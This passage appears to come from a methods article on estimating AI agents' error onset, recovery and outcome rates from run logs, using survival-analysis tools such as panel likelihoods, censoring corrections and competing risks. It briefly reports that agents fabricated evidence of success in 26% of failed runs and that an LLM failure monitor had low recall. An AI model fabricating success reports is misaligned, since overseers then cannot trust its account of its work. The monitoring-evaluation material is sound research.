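The median recovery window, measured within each run, was only one step, even though the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. A median of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 3, 12 and 13, the medians are 7 and 12, but the windows are 1, 5 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. The windows also varied a lot, with none in 39% of failed runs and more than ten steps in 239 runs.

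Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible. The invented agent has a 0.20 chance of recovering at each step in error, yet every one of its failed runs has a point after which it never recovers. The one-step window therefore can't be used as the length of an error spell.

The median delay before the first visible sign covers only the runs that showed one. In a run that ended without any sign, the delay was at least as long as the rest of the run after the error, so leaving such runs out probably makes the median too low. In one run, the agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed silently. The agent then built a website in the wrong directory, and nothing looked wrong until a command at step 23 reported that there was no repository there. Acting on an unverified assumption, as this agent did, was the most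 common cause of decisive errors (30.7%), and it may not trigger an error message until much later.

Agents also don't always act on visible signs. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one sign before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. An agent's own report can't serve as a check either, because in 26% of failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in.

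Errors were also common in successful runs, and in 71% of those runs the agent recovered from at least one. The figure for the invented agent is 40%. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts lasted a median of twelve. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery, but these medians don't show where the cap should be. The length of a failed attempt depends partly on when the agent gives up, and a sensible cap would depend on how likely an agent is to recover after, say, six steps of trying.

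Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect failures as they happened. They cut 600 runs, half of which had failed, at various points to make 2,659 partial traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given each trace without the outcome and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were right, was 82%. Its *recall* (sensitivity) was 18.2% when it was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. Adding the requirements raised recall most for errors that violated them (from 3% to 22% where the agent had ignored a stated requirement) and least for problems in the environment (from 38% to 42%).

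The monitor's median warning time before lock-in was zero steps. It also missed at least 71% of the traces that were past lock-in, so a step without an alarm can't count as verified good. Its precision would be lower where failures are rarer. If one partial trace in ten were past lock-in and the monitor wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others, only about 56% of its alarms would be right.

### Where in the interval the error began

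The rates themselves contain information about the date of an onset. Suppose the invented agent is on track at step 4 and in error at step 8. If we ignore any recovery in between, four paths are possible:

| Onset at step | Probability of the path | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 × 0.70³ = 0.0206 | 0.165 |
| 6 | 0.90 × 0.06 × 0.70² = 0.0265 | 0.212 |
| 7 | 0.90² × 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.0340 | 0.273 |
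| 8 | 0.90³ × 0.06 = 0.0437 | 0.350 |

The error is more likely to have started at one of the later steps because this agent tends to stay on track longer than it stays in error. An earlier start would be more likely for an agent with long errors and short on-track stretches.

The four paths have a total probability of 0.1248, but this leaves out runs in which the agent fell into error, recovered and relapsed before step 8. Matrix multiplication includes them automatically. If *Q* is the matrix of moves between on track and in error, then *Q* multiplied by itself *h* times gives the probabilities of moving between the two conditions over *h* steps, whatever happened in between:

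$$Q^4=\begin{pmatrix}0.706&0.127\\0.424&0.283\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-right entry, 0.1271 before rounding, is the probability of being in error at step 8 after being on track at step 4. Paths with an unseen recovery and relapse contribute only 2% of it. That share rises to 17% over ten steps and 48% over twenty, so it's safe to ignore unseen recoveries only when the checks are close together.

The likelihood of a whole run is the product of these probabilities over the gaps between checks, multiplied by the probability of the ending. Suppose the invented agent is on track at step 1, in error at step 5, and successful straight after step 7. It must have been on track at step 7, so the likelihood is

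$$(Q^4)_{12}\times(Q^2)_{21}\times0.04=0.127\times0.32\times0.04=0.0016,$$

where state 1 is on track and state 2 is in error. This is the same calculation as the forward recursion with most of the labels missing. If the checks themselves can be wrong, the labeller's error probabilities enter at the checked steps in the usual way.

Statisticians use the term *panel data* for such records, which show each subject's state only at certain times. *The Analysis of Panel Data Under a Markov Assumption* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1985) developed a standard method for them, which the msm package implements. Gorfine and colleagues explain that the method works in continuous time, so it replaces *Q<sup>h</sup>* with the exponential of a matrix of intensities. Kendall and colleagues note that multiplying the one-step matrix is enough for data on a regular grid. Agent logs most resemble the records in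 *Incidence and mortality of Alzheimer's disease or dementia using an illness-death model* (Commenges, Joly and colleagues, 2004), where doctors assess dementia only at visits but the date of death is known.

The EM algorithm can maximise this likelihood by spreading each uncertain onset over the steps at which it could have happened. The formula is a discrete version of one given by Gomon and Putter (2024), in *Non-parametric estimation of transition intensities in interval censored Markov multi-state models*. The expected number of onsets at the *k*th step of a gap of *h* steps, between a good check and a bad one, is

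$$\frac{(Q^{k-1})_{11}\times0.06\times(Q^{h-k})_{22}}{(Q^h)_{12}}.$$

For steps 5 to 8, this gives 0.175, 0.213, 0.272 and 0.358. The total is 1.018 instead of 1 because the agent may have recovered unobserved and then relapsed. The algorithm therefore also adds 0.018 of a recovery.

The correction for unseen recoveries relies heavily on the assumption of constant rates. Gomon and Putter let rates change freely over time, but they have to exclude processes that can return to an earlier state. If a process can return, checks can't show how many times a subject has visited each state, and nothing else in the model supplies that number. Agents do return to earlier states, so their unseen visits can be estimated only by assuming something about the rates, for example that they stay constant throughout a run.

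### Comparing three ways of dating an error

Suppose a check at step 4 finds no error, but one is found at step 8. Two simpler methods are to date the error to step 8, when it was noticed, or to step 6, the midpoint between the check and the discovery. The average of the four possible steps, weighted by the probabilities in the first table, is 6.8. For a single error, the midpoint is a reasonable guess.

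For the rates, the dates matter less than the spells that fall between checks. Suppose a reliable tester inspects all 300 runs of the invented agent at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the log records how each run ended. The three methods then give these expected results:

| Method | Onsets | Recoveries | Steps in error | Onset rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating at notice | 212 | 112 | 875 | 0.041 | 0.128 |
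| Dating at the midpoint | 212 | 112 | 1,050 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| Likelihood | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.200 |

The first two methods count at most one change of state between consecutive observations, including the ending, which shows the state at the last step. Both therefore miss 88 onsets and 88 recoveries. The midpoint method comes closer to the true number of steps in error, but its estimated recovery rate is worse. This is because dating errors at notice undercounts both recoveries and steps in error, and the two undercounts partly cancel in the rate. The likelihood gives the right answer here because the agent's rates are constant. In a finite batch, its estimates would be less precise than those from runs with a correct label at every step.

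Medical simulations also favour the midpoint over the date of notice when the only problem is timing. *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data* (Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single irreversible change of state and estimated how its risk varied over time. With midpoints, the 95% intervals contained the true risk only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the setting. Using the date of notice was consistently worse because it shifted the whole estimated risk curve later. Estimates of how much a risk factor raised the risk were accurate with either date.

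Comparisons between agents may be wrong, as well as the rates, when other things can happen between checks. *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data* (2025) cites earlier work on dementia in which ignoring the intervals biased both the estimated incidence and its association with risk factors. In those data, people could die between visits, which the simulation by Wiegrebe and colleagues didn't allow. In *On a penalised likelihood approach for joint modelling of longitudinal covariates* (2024), dating events at the midpoint led to large biases in some of the estimated effects, even though a likelihood method was available for the same data. An agent that repairs its errors quickly will have more of them hidden between checks than one that repairs them slowly, so dating errors at the midpoint could easily distort a comparison between the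 two.

### Short error spells that nobody notices

A labeller who reads every step but needs time to recognise an error will also miss some errors. The invented agent's error spells each have a 0.70² = 0.49 chance of lasting more than two steps. The other 51% end within two steps, so a labeller who needs longer than that to notice an error will miss them all. A labeller who needed more than ten steps would miss 97% of all spells. *Failure as a Process* reports a median delay of about ten steps, but this figure can't simply be applied to all errors because it comes from decisive errors in failed runs, and errors that agents repair may well be easier to see.

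Suppose the labeller recognises each error at its third step. Of the 300 spells, 147 last that long, and 98 of those end in recovery. The estimated recovery rate now depends on which steps we count:

| Spells and steps counted | Spells | Steps in error | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed spells, from the third step | 147 | 490 | 98 | 0.20 |
| Noticed spells, from their true onset | 147 | 784 | 98 | 0.125 |
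| The same, plus short spells exposed by a failed run | 198 | 856 | 98 | 0.11 |

Counting steps from the true onset of each noticed error makes the estimate worse. The first two steps of these spells can't contain a recovery, because the labeller would not have noticed an error that ended that soon. Including them adds 294 steps to the denominator but no recoveries. Survival analysts call this problem *left truncation*, and the remedy is to count each spell only from the step at which it could first have entered the data. A labeller who traces an error back to its onset should therefore still record the step at which they noticed it.

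Rereading failed runs to find the cause lowers the estimate further, because it adds 51 short spells that ended in failure but none of the 102 that ended in recovery. The agent then seems to recover from 49% of its errors instead of 67%.

If the chance of leaving the error state is constant, we can also estimate how many spells the labeller missed. The noticed spells end 147 times in 490 steps, or 0.30 per step, so 0.70² = 0.49 of all spells should last long enough to be noticed. Dividing 147 by 0.49 gives 300 spells, which at 0.30 per step should contain 1,000 steps in error. The remaining 5,000 steps are on track, and the onset rate is 0.06 again. Without the correction, counting from the third step would give an onset rate of 147/5,510 = 0.027. The correction fails if short errors differ from long ones. For example, an agent might fix most of its typing mistakes at once and its planning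 mistakes slowly, and we could then learn little from the long spells about how many typing mistakes it made.

Missed spells are an old problem in dementia research, because a person can develop dementia after one visit and die before the next. An ordinary survival analysis treats such a person as healthy until death, and so underestimates how often people develop the disease. *A penalized likelihood approach for an illness-death model with interval-censored data* (Joly, Commenges and colleagues, 2002) uses a likelihood that allows for death with or without undiagnosed dementia, and a penalty that keeps the estimated risks smooth over time.

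The same uncertainty arises in cancer care. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2,232 patients who had surgery for soft tissue sarcoma. Their doctors looked for new tumours only at follow-up visits. If a scan found new tumours after an earlier scan found none, the tumours appeared at an unknown time between the two. If a patient died after a last scan that found none, it is uncertain whether new tumours developed at all.

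Labellers probably miss more errors in successful agent runs than in failed ones, because a passing run gives them little reason to look for errors the agent quickly fixed. The medical methods also apply to agents, but while a dementia study that ignores unseen illness mainly underestimates onsets, an agent study that ignores unseen errors is likely to underestimate recoveries as well.

### Checks prompted by trouble

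The panel likelihood also assumes that the timing of the checks carries no extra information about the agent's state. Gomon and Putter allow the time of the next check to depend on everything known at the last one, but not on what has happened since. An operator who finds an error can therefore decide to check every two steps from then on, but checking because the agent has just started behaving strangely breaks the condition.

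Health records can contain both kinds of check. In the UK Biobank data that Wiegrebe and colleagues analysed, the median gap between kidney tests was 1.46 years for healthy people, 0.68 for those with mild disease and 0.27 for those with severe disease. The likelihood is still valid if doctors chose these gaps based on the previous result, but not if patients came in early because they felt worse. Other studies, such as *Hidden multistate models to study multimorbidity trajectories* (2026), assume test timing is independent of the disease.

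Prompted checks can severely distort the estimated rates. Suppose 1,000 runs of the invented agent are on track at step 4. By step 8, about 706 are on track, 127 are in error and the rest have ended. An operator who inspects 90% of the runs in error and 10% of those on track will see 114 runs in error and 71 on track. So 62% of the inspected runs are in error, compared with 15% of all the runs still going. Fitting the onset rate to these inspections as if they had been scheduled gives about 0.38 instead of 0.06, even with the recovery rate and the chances of success and failure set to their true values.

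An agent's own tests are often prompted checks too, because agents tend to run them after a risky change or when they think they have finished. Their results are still useful, but it would be a mistake to treat them as scheduled checks. It is safer to set separate checkpoints in advance, for instance at every fifth step, and inspect the work there whether or not anything looks wrong. Random checkpoints are even better if the agent works in a regular rhythm. For example, if it edits files for four steps and tests them on the fifth, a check at every fifth step might always come just after a repair.

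Alarms can still be useful if the analyst knows when they did *not* go off. An alarm that runs at every step is another labeller with its own sensitivity and specificity, so the hidden Markov model should include its result at every step, whether or not it went off. If the operator's decision to inspect depends only on this alarm and earlier results, the model already includes the reason for the inspection, and the inspection no longer causes bias. *Assessing treatment efficacy for interval-censored endpoints using multistate semi-Markov models* (2025) similarly reconstructs infections from PCR tests, symptoms and antibodies, which become available at different times.

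Unlike doctors, agent researchers can often save a copy of the environment after every step and check it later. They can choose which copies to test after the run has ended, when testing can't affect what the agent does. If step 4 is good and step 8 is bad, testing the copy from step 6 halves the interval, and one more test identifies the step where the work went bad. For a gap of 20 steps, five tests are enough. Each choice depends only on results already in the data, so the likelihood remains valid if the researchers apply the same rule to passing and failing runs. This search finds only one change from good to bad, so it can miss an earlier error that the agent had already repaired. Finding those errors requires testing more copies from the stretches that look good.

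## Handling runs cut off by a step budget

Most evaluations limit how long an agent can work, so some runs stop before they have succeeded or failed. With a cap of 20 steps, 44% of the invented agent's runs succeed, 20% fail, and 36% are still going when the scaffold stops them. Without a cap, 67% would succeed and 33% would fail. To estimate the uncapped rates from the capped ones, we need to know why each run stopped.

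### How runs stop

An agent can end its own run by submitting an answer, right or wrong, or by giving up. Otherwise, the run ends because it reaches a cap on steps, tokens, money or time, fills the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), or crashes.

Evaluation software often logs why a run stopped. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate limits on messages, model calls, tokens, cost and time. According to UK AISI's *inspect ai.event*, the log entry for a run that hits a limit gives the type of limit, and stops by an operator have their own type. But Inspect still scores these runs, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that it nearly always marks them "incorrect", so anyone who reads only the scores will count them as failures.

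Some benchmarks distinguish between the reasons a run ended. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on power-grid problems, has separate final statuses for runs that succeed, runs that use up their budget of ten manoeuvres, and runs that time out after 2,400 seconds. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives coding agents 80 steps and separates runs that the agent ended, by declaring the task complete or escalating to a human, from runs that the scaffold ended. By contrast, *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to classify its failed runs, telling it that each run is definitely a failure and listing time limits, step limits and context overflow as possible reasons.

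At least in safety research, most evaluations seem to treat running out of budget and failing as the same outcome. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not distinguish the two. The 79 include evaluations that never mentioned the distinction, so some of their logs may still show which runs ran out of budget.

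Released traces show how much the endings vary between models. The software cooperative nilenso counted the exit statuses of 730 runs per model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Here are the counts from nilenso's *Reference Tables*, with runs grouped by the problem that the scaffold recorded:

| How the run ended | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean submission | 643 | 438 |
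| Command timeout | 18 | 102 |
| Unspecified error | 46 | 73 |
| Context window full | 2 | 72 |
| Total time limit | 4 | 31 |
| Cost limit | 14 | 1 |
| Badly formatted output | 3 | 12 |
| No status recorded | 0 | 1 |

So 12% of Claude's runs and 40% of GPT-5's ended with some kind of problem. Claude solved only 319 tasks in total, so at least half of its clean submissions were wrong.

Most of the runs with a problem still have a submission (75 of 87 for Claude and 185 of 292 for GPT-5). Claude's runs contain 718 submissions, but the agent made only 656 of them itself. For GPT-5, the agent made 537 of 623. The scaffold apparently submitted the remaining patches as they stood when the run stopped. A failed test on a half-finished patch doesn't show that the agent would have failed with more time. But the work may already have been wrong, so the labelling guide in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*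 (2026) allows a run to count as both a timeout and a wrong answer.

### Which endings are outcomes

Whether a capped run counts as a failure or as censored depends on the question. For someone who will deploy the agent with the same 20-step cap, the relevant figure is the success rate within 20 steps, which is 44%. No runs are censored in this case, because an unfinished run didn't succeed in time. Estimating how often the agent would eventually succeed is harder, because the log doesn't show how the 36% of runs that hit the cap would have ended.

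| How the run stopped | Success within this budget | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Success | Success |
| Wrong answer | No success | Failure |
| Agent gave up | No success | Failure, or a separate outcome |
| Step cap | No success | Censored |
| Token, cost or time cap | No success | Censored, perhaps informatively |
| Full context window | No success | Failure for this agent |
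| Crash outside the agent | Run it again | Censored |

How to count a run that fills the context window is debatable. The window is part of the agent, so the run is a failure unless the scaffold can summarise the conversation and carry on. If the question is how the same model would do with a larger window, the run is censored. Giving up may also need its own absorbing state, because an agent that correctly reports an impossible task has done better than one that submits a wrong answer. Bouke's model has one for this reason.

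Counting unfinished runs as failures and dropping them are both wrong ways to estimate how often an agent eventually succeeds. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 44%, when the true rate is 67%. Dropping them gives 69%, which is close mostly by luck, because the unfinished runs would go on to succeed at a similar rate, 62%. The error from dropping them would be much larger for an agent that succeeds quickly and fails slowly.

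### A fixed cap does not bias the rates

A cap of 20 steps hides any later steps in longer runs but doesn't affect the steps before it. In the invented example, each step on track has a 0.06 chance of leading to an error, whether or not the scaffold later stops the run. We can therefore count moves as before, as long as we count only moves we could have seen.

The last step needs some care. After step 20 we know whether the run succeeded or failed, but not whether an unfinished run would have been on track or in error at step 21. The simplest remedy is to use only the moves out of the first 19 steps, in finished and unfinished runs alike. For 300 runs, the expected counts (rounded) are:

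| From | Steps | Stays | Moves to the other condition | Ends of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 3,227 | 2,904 | 194 onsets | 129 successes |
| In error | 572 | 400 | 114 recoveries | 57 failures |

The onset rate is 194/3,227 = 0.06 and the recovery rate is 114/572 = 0.20, as they should be. The cap makes the estimates somewhat less precise, because there are 114 recoveries to count instead of 200, but it does not bias them. A likelihood can also use step 20 by including, for each unfinished run, the probability that the run would not end there, which is 0.96 if it was on track at that step and 0.90 if it was in error.

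The two shortcuts do much more damage to the rates than to the success rate:

| Treatment of the unfinished runs | Onset rate | Recovery rate | Success per on-track step | Failure per in-error step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Coded as failures | 0.058 | 0.193 | 0.040 | 0.134 |
| Dropped | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.091 | 0.204 |

Coding the 108 unfinished runs as failures also adds a direct transition from on track to failure, which this agent never makes. Because 88 of those runs were on track at step 20, the fitted chain gives this transition a probability of 0.027 per step. By the flow-balance identity, the chain then predicts 44% success however large the budget. Dropping the unfinished runs instead leaves only those that ended quickly, which makes success and failure each look about twice as likely per step as they are.

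A larger evaluation can combine runs with different caps. Suppose half of the 300 runs had a cap of 20 steps and the other half a cap of 40. Dividing successes by runs gives 52%, which mixes the success rates for the two caps. A better estimate uses all 300 runs for the first 20 steps and only the second group after that. By step 20, 44.2% of runs have succeeded and 36.0% are still going. Of the runs still going in the second group, 41% succeed by step 40, so the estimated success rate within 40 steps is 0.442 + 0.360 × 0.41 = 59%.

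All this requires a cap set in advance. Bouke adds that telling the agent its budget may change its behavior, for example by making it rush from step 15. The rates are then still correct for that budget but may not apply to others. In his audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

### Caps on tokens, money and time

A token cap can stop runs with errors after fewer steps than other runs. An agent that hasn't yet recovered from an error may use more tokens per step because it reads long error messages, reruns tests and reasons at length. By default, Inspect's token limit also counts the model's input, which usually includes the earlier conversation, so a long error message can keep adding to the token count of later steps even after the agent has recovered.

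For example, of 1,000 runs of the invented agent that have reached step 20, about 806 are on track and 194 are in error, so 32 succeed and 19 fail right after that step. If a token cap has already stopped half of the runs in error, 903 runs remain, of which 32 succeed and about 10 fail. The chance of failure at this step then appears to be 1.1% instead of 1.9%. An analysis that records only successes and failures would treat the missing runs as similar to the remaining ones, and so would underestimate how often the agent fails.

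Labelling the steps solves this version of the problem. The 97 remaining runs in error still recover with probability 0.20 and fail with probability 0.10, because the cap depended on their current state and not on what they would do next. The censoring is still independent in Gorfine and colleagues' sense, which allows stopping to depend on a run's past if the data include that past.

The labels aren't enough if token use also depends on something they don't capture. Suppose half of the 1,000 steps in error belong to errors that use few tokens and have a recovery rate of 0.30, and half to errors that use many tokens and have a recovery rate of 0.10. The average recovery rate is 0.20. If a token cap removes half of the steps in the second group, 175 recoveries remain in 750 steps, and the estimated rate rises to 0.23. The agent appears to recover more easily because the cap has removed many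 of the steps where recovery was less likely.

Some evidence suggests that such stops mostly affect runs in trouble. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* describes 80,036 runs by older open models. A full context window ended 30.4% of the runs that didn't solve the task but only 5.3% of those that did. Part of this gap arises because a run stopped with a half-finished patch is unlikely to pass, even if it was going well. But Nebius also had to filter out runs that filled the context window by looping, such as by repeating a failing action, and those runs were clearly not a random selection.

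Other stopping rules depend more obviously on how the agent is doing. *WorldBench* (2026) stops a run after five identical actions in a row, which is a sensible way to save money but removes runs that are especially unlikely to recover. In the benchmark *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent delegates work to subagents, and all of them share an emergency limit of five million tokens. One subagent stuck in a loop could therefore use up the limit and cut off a main agent that was on track.

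A clock-time limit can stop a run because the model provider was busy, which has little to do with errors, or because the agent started a command that never finished. Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which excludes most of the waiting. A time limit can also interrupt a step halfway, whereas Inspect checks the token limit only when the agent calls the model. If the interrupted step was a long test that would have exposed an error, the log won't contain the test's result.

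The easiest precaution is to record token use at each step. Inspect records the number of model calls and the metered token use for each run, but an analyst needs the running total to see whether runs in error use tokens faster. If they do, the next step is to estimate the chance that a run has not yet been cut off, given its condition and token use so far, and to weight each remaining run by one over that chance. In the example, the token cap cut off half of the runs in error, so each remaining one counts twice. The 97 remaining runs then represent the original 194, and the estimated chance of failure returns to 1.9%. Gorfine and colleagues describe this method as *inverse probability of censoring weighting*. It can't help if the cap has removed every run of some kind, because no runs of that kind remain to be weighted.

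It also helps to report how much the estimate could depend on the unfinished runs. With the 20-step cap, the eventual success rate must lie between 44%, if every unfinished run would have failed, and 80%, if every one would have succeeded. With a 40-step cap, the range narrows to between 59% and 71%. These bounds need no assumption about why the runs stopped, but they are often too wide to be useful. Another option is to vary one assumption at a time and see how much the estimate changes. If the invented agent recovered only half as often after step 20 as before it, its eventual success rate would be 63% instead of 67%, so a drop in recovery of that size has a fairly small effect here.

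### Competing risks

Success and failure are *competing risks*, because a run that ends in one can't later end in the other. Many evaluations have no step labels and record only how each run ended and at which step. The standard methods for competing risks work on these data too.

The *cause-specific hazard* of success, *h<sub>S</sub>*(*t*), is the chance that a run still going at step *t* succeeds at that step, and *h<sub>F</sub>*(*t*) is the same for failure. We estimate each by dividing the number of runs that end that way at step *t* by the number still going. The *cumulative incidence* of success is the share of runs that have succeeded by step *K*:

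$$F_S(K)=\sum_{t=1}^{K}h_S(t)\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\bigl(1-h_S(j)-h_F(j)\bigr).$$

The product is the chance that the run is still going when it reaches step *t*. If both hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

$$F_S(K)=\frac{h_S}{h_S+h_F}\Bigl[1-(1-h_S-h_F)^K\Bigr].$$

Bouke derives both formulas for agents. The competing endings are completing the task, stopping safely and acting outside the permitted scope. He points out that the ratio of the hazards isn't enough to predict how many runs reach each ending within a budget. If two hazards are both 0.01 per step, each ending accounts for 9% of runs after ten steps, but if both are 0.10, each accounts for 45%.

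The Aalen–Johansen estimator extends this calculation to any number of states by multiplying the matrices for the separate steps, each estimated from the runs still under observation:

$$\hat P(K)=\hat P_1\,\hat P_2\cdots\hat P_K.$$

The row for runs that start on track gives the estimated share in each state after *K* steps. If every run has the same cap, this only reproduces the observed shares of 44%, 20% and 36%. The method is useful when caps differ, as in the example with caps of 20 and 40. The estimator keeps its protection against violations of the Markov assumption under a fixed step cap, but loses it under a token cap that depends on the agent's condition.

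A common mistake is to use the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, the usual method for a single type of event, and to treat failures as censored. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}\bigl(1-h_S(t)\bigr),$$

which is the share of runs that would succeed if failed runs could somehow carry on and succeed as often as the others. Take 100 runs of another invented agent over three steps:

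| Step | Still going | Succeed | Fail | Actual success so far | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 35% | 49% |

For the runs in the table, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 49% success when the true figure is 35%, and 71% failure when the true figure is 55%. The two estimates add up to 120%. The cumulative incidence formula gives the correct success rate, 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 35%. For the first invented agent, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 49% success within 20 steps instead of 44%. With enough steps, its estimate would approach 100%, even though a third of that agent's runs fail.

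The Kaplan–Meier estimate is suitable when no other event can prevent the one being studied. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study when an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode. Episodes can end only with such a claim or at step 20, when agents that haven't made one are censored.

Fine and Gray (1999) proposed a different hazard that leads directly to the cumulative incidence. Their *subdistribution hazard* of success keeps failed runs in the denominator, as if they were still waiting to succeed:

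$$h_S^*(t)=\frac{F_S(t)-F_S(t-1)}{1-F_S(t-1)},\qquad F_S(K)=1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}\bigl(1-h_S^*(t)\bigr).$$

In the table, it is 20/100 = 0.20 at the first step, 10/80 = 0.125 at the second and 5/70 = 0.071 at the third. Subtracting each value from 1, multiplying the results and subtracting the product from 1 gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.929 = 35% again. When caps differ between runs, a failed run stays in the denominator until the step where it would have reached its own cap.

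The subdistribution hazard falls over the three steps only because failed runs accumulate in the denominator. A run that is still going has the same 0.20 chance of success at each step. Fine and Gray use this hazard in a regression model, where it is convenient for describing how a feature of a run affects the chance of success by step *K*. It is a poor guide to how the agent works, because a feature that only makes failure more common also appears to reduce the hazard of success. The cause-specific hazards, or the rates of the four-state chain, describe how the agent works better.

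### Runs that could never succeed

Every run of the invented agent would end if it had enough steps, but a real agent may keep working until the cap on a task that is impossible or that it has made impossible. According to Bouke, OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its ExploitGym evaluation, and acknowledged that some of the tasks were impossible.

A short cap makes these runs look the same as slow ones. Suppose every run of one agent has a 0.03 chance of success per step. For a second agent, 30% of runs can never succeed, and the other 70% have a 0.048 chance per step. Neither agent ever submits a wrong answer. The shares that have succeeded are:

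| Steps | Every run is slow | 30% can never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 46% | 44% |
| 50 | 78% | 64% |
| 100 | 95% | 69% |

The agents differ greatly after 100 steps, but with a 20-step cap and 300 runs each, the differences are well within chance variation. The second agent's remaining runs become less likely to succeed as hopeless runs make up more of them, but at step 20 this means about four successes instead of five.

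Medical statisticians use *cure models* for the same problem, because some patients are cured and will never relapse however long the study lasts. For agents, the model is

$$F_S(t)=\pi\,G(t),$$

where π is the share of runs that can succeed and *G*(*t*) is the share of those that have done so by step *t*. Before the curve levels off, a smaller π with a faster *G* fits about as well as a larger π with a slower one. More runs with the same cap would eventually separate the two agents in the table, but only because we assumed constant chances. If some runs had a 0.001 chance of success per step instead of none, only 2% of them would succeed within 20 steps, and no realistic number of runs would tell us that the rest would get there in the end.

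Failures can flatten a success curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that there are hopeless runs either. The invented agent's curve levels off at 67% because the other runs have failed. But if the runs still going almost never succeed over a long stretch of further steps, many of them are probably hopeless.

The most direct way to find out how capped runs would have ended is to give some of them more steps. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* compares the same coding agents with limits of 100 and 500 turns. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, the larger limit raised the success rate from 64.7% to 66.5% on one benchmark and left it about the same on another (36.3% and 35.5%). So either few runs reached 100 turns or most of those that did had little chance of success. If we assumed that capped runs would succeed as often as the others, we could badly overestimate how much this agent would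 gain from a larger budget.

Another approach is to restart the agent many times from saved points in a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did this for 47 coding runs, 18 of which had hit the step cap. The agent could solve each task in roughly a quarter to three quarters of attempts. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and in every failed run the agent had lost its chance of solving the task before its last step. Some capped runs are therefore already beyond recovery when they reach the cap, even though the agent can solve the task.

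When a task is impossible from the start, its designer often knows the reason and can label it. *Knowing When to Stop* places obstacles in its tasks and uses fixed rules to find the first step at which the agent has enough evidence that an obstacle will last. If a run continues past that step to the 80-step cap, we have good reason to count it as unable to succeed rather than as needing more steps.

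## Checking whether the data can determine the rates

Under a short step cap, a slow agent can look the same as an agent with some hopeless runs, and a larger sample hardly helps to tell them apart. Onset and recovery rates can have the same problem. A set of rates is *identifiable* if no other set would produce the same distribution of data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether we could work out the parameters if we knew the distribution of the observations exactly. If we couldn't, the rates would be as uncertain after a million runs as after a thousand. Rosychuk and Thompson, in *Parameter Identifiability Issues in a Latent Markov Model for Misclassified Binary Responses*, distinguish identifiability from *estimability*, which also depends on the particular data set. Rates can be identifiable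 but hard to estimate from 300 runs, in which case more runs help.

### What a pass rate determines

Write *a* for the onset rate, *b* for the recovery rate, *f* for the chance of failing at each step in error, and *s* for the chance of succeeding at each step on track. An on-track stretch ends in success with probability *s*/(*s* + *a*). Otherwise it ends in an error, from which the agent recovers with probability *b*/(*b* + *f*) and is then back where it started. The probability *P* of eventual success therefore satisfies

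$$P=\frac{s}{s+a}+\frac{a}{s+a}\cdot\frac{b}{b+f}\,P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{s(b+f)}{s(b+f)+af}.$$

For the invented agent, this is 0.012/0.018 = 2/3. The odds of success show more clearly what a pass rate measures:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{s}{a\,f/(b+f)}.$$

The denominator is the rate of onsets that the agent never repairs. The invented agent has 0.06 onsets per on-track step and fails to repair a third of them, which gives 0.02. The other agent from the first section, with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0, repairs none of its errors, so its rate is also 0.02, and with the same *s* it has the same pass rate. A pass rate determines only this ratio of unrepaired onsets to completions. Longer tasks would not distinguish the two agents either if the extra length only lowered *s*, so a curve of success against task length can also fail to distinguish them.

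Adding the average length of a run may not help either. If the agent that never recovers has the same failure probability as the invented agent, *f* = 0.10, both average 16.7 steps on track and 3.3 in error, so their runs have the same average length.

### What the times of success and failure add

The exact step at which each run ends does separate the two agents. Every run starts on track, success comes only from the on-track state, and failure comes only from the error state. The chances of the earliest endings are then:

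| Ending | Formula | Invented agent | Agent that never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after step 1 | *s* | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Success after step 2 | *s*(1 − *a* − *s*) | 0.0360 | 0.0376 |
| Failure after step 2 | *af* | 0.0060 | 0.0020 |
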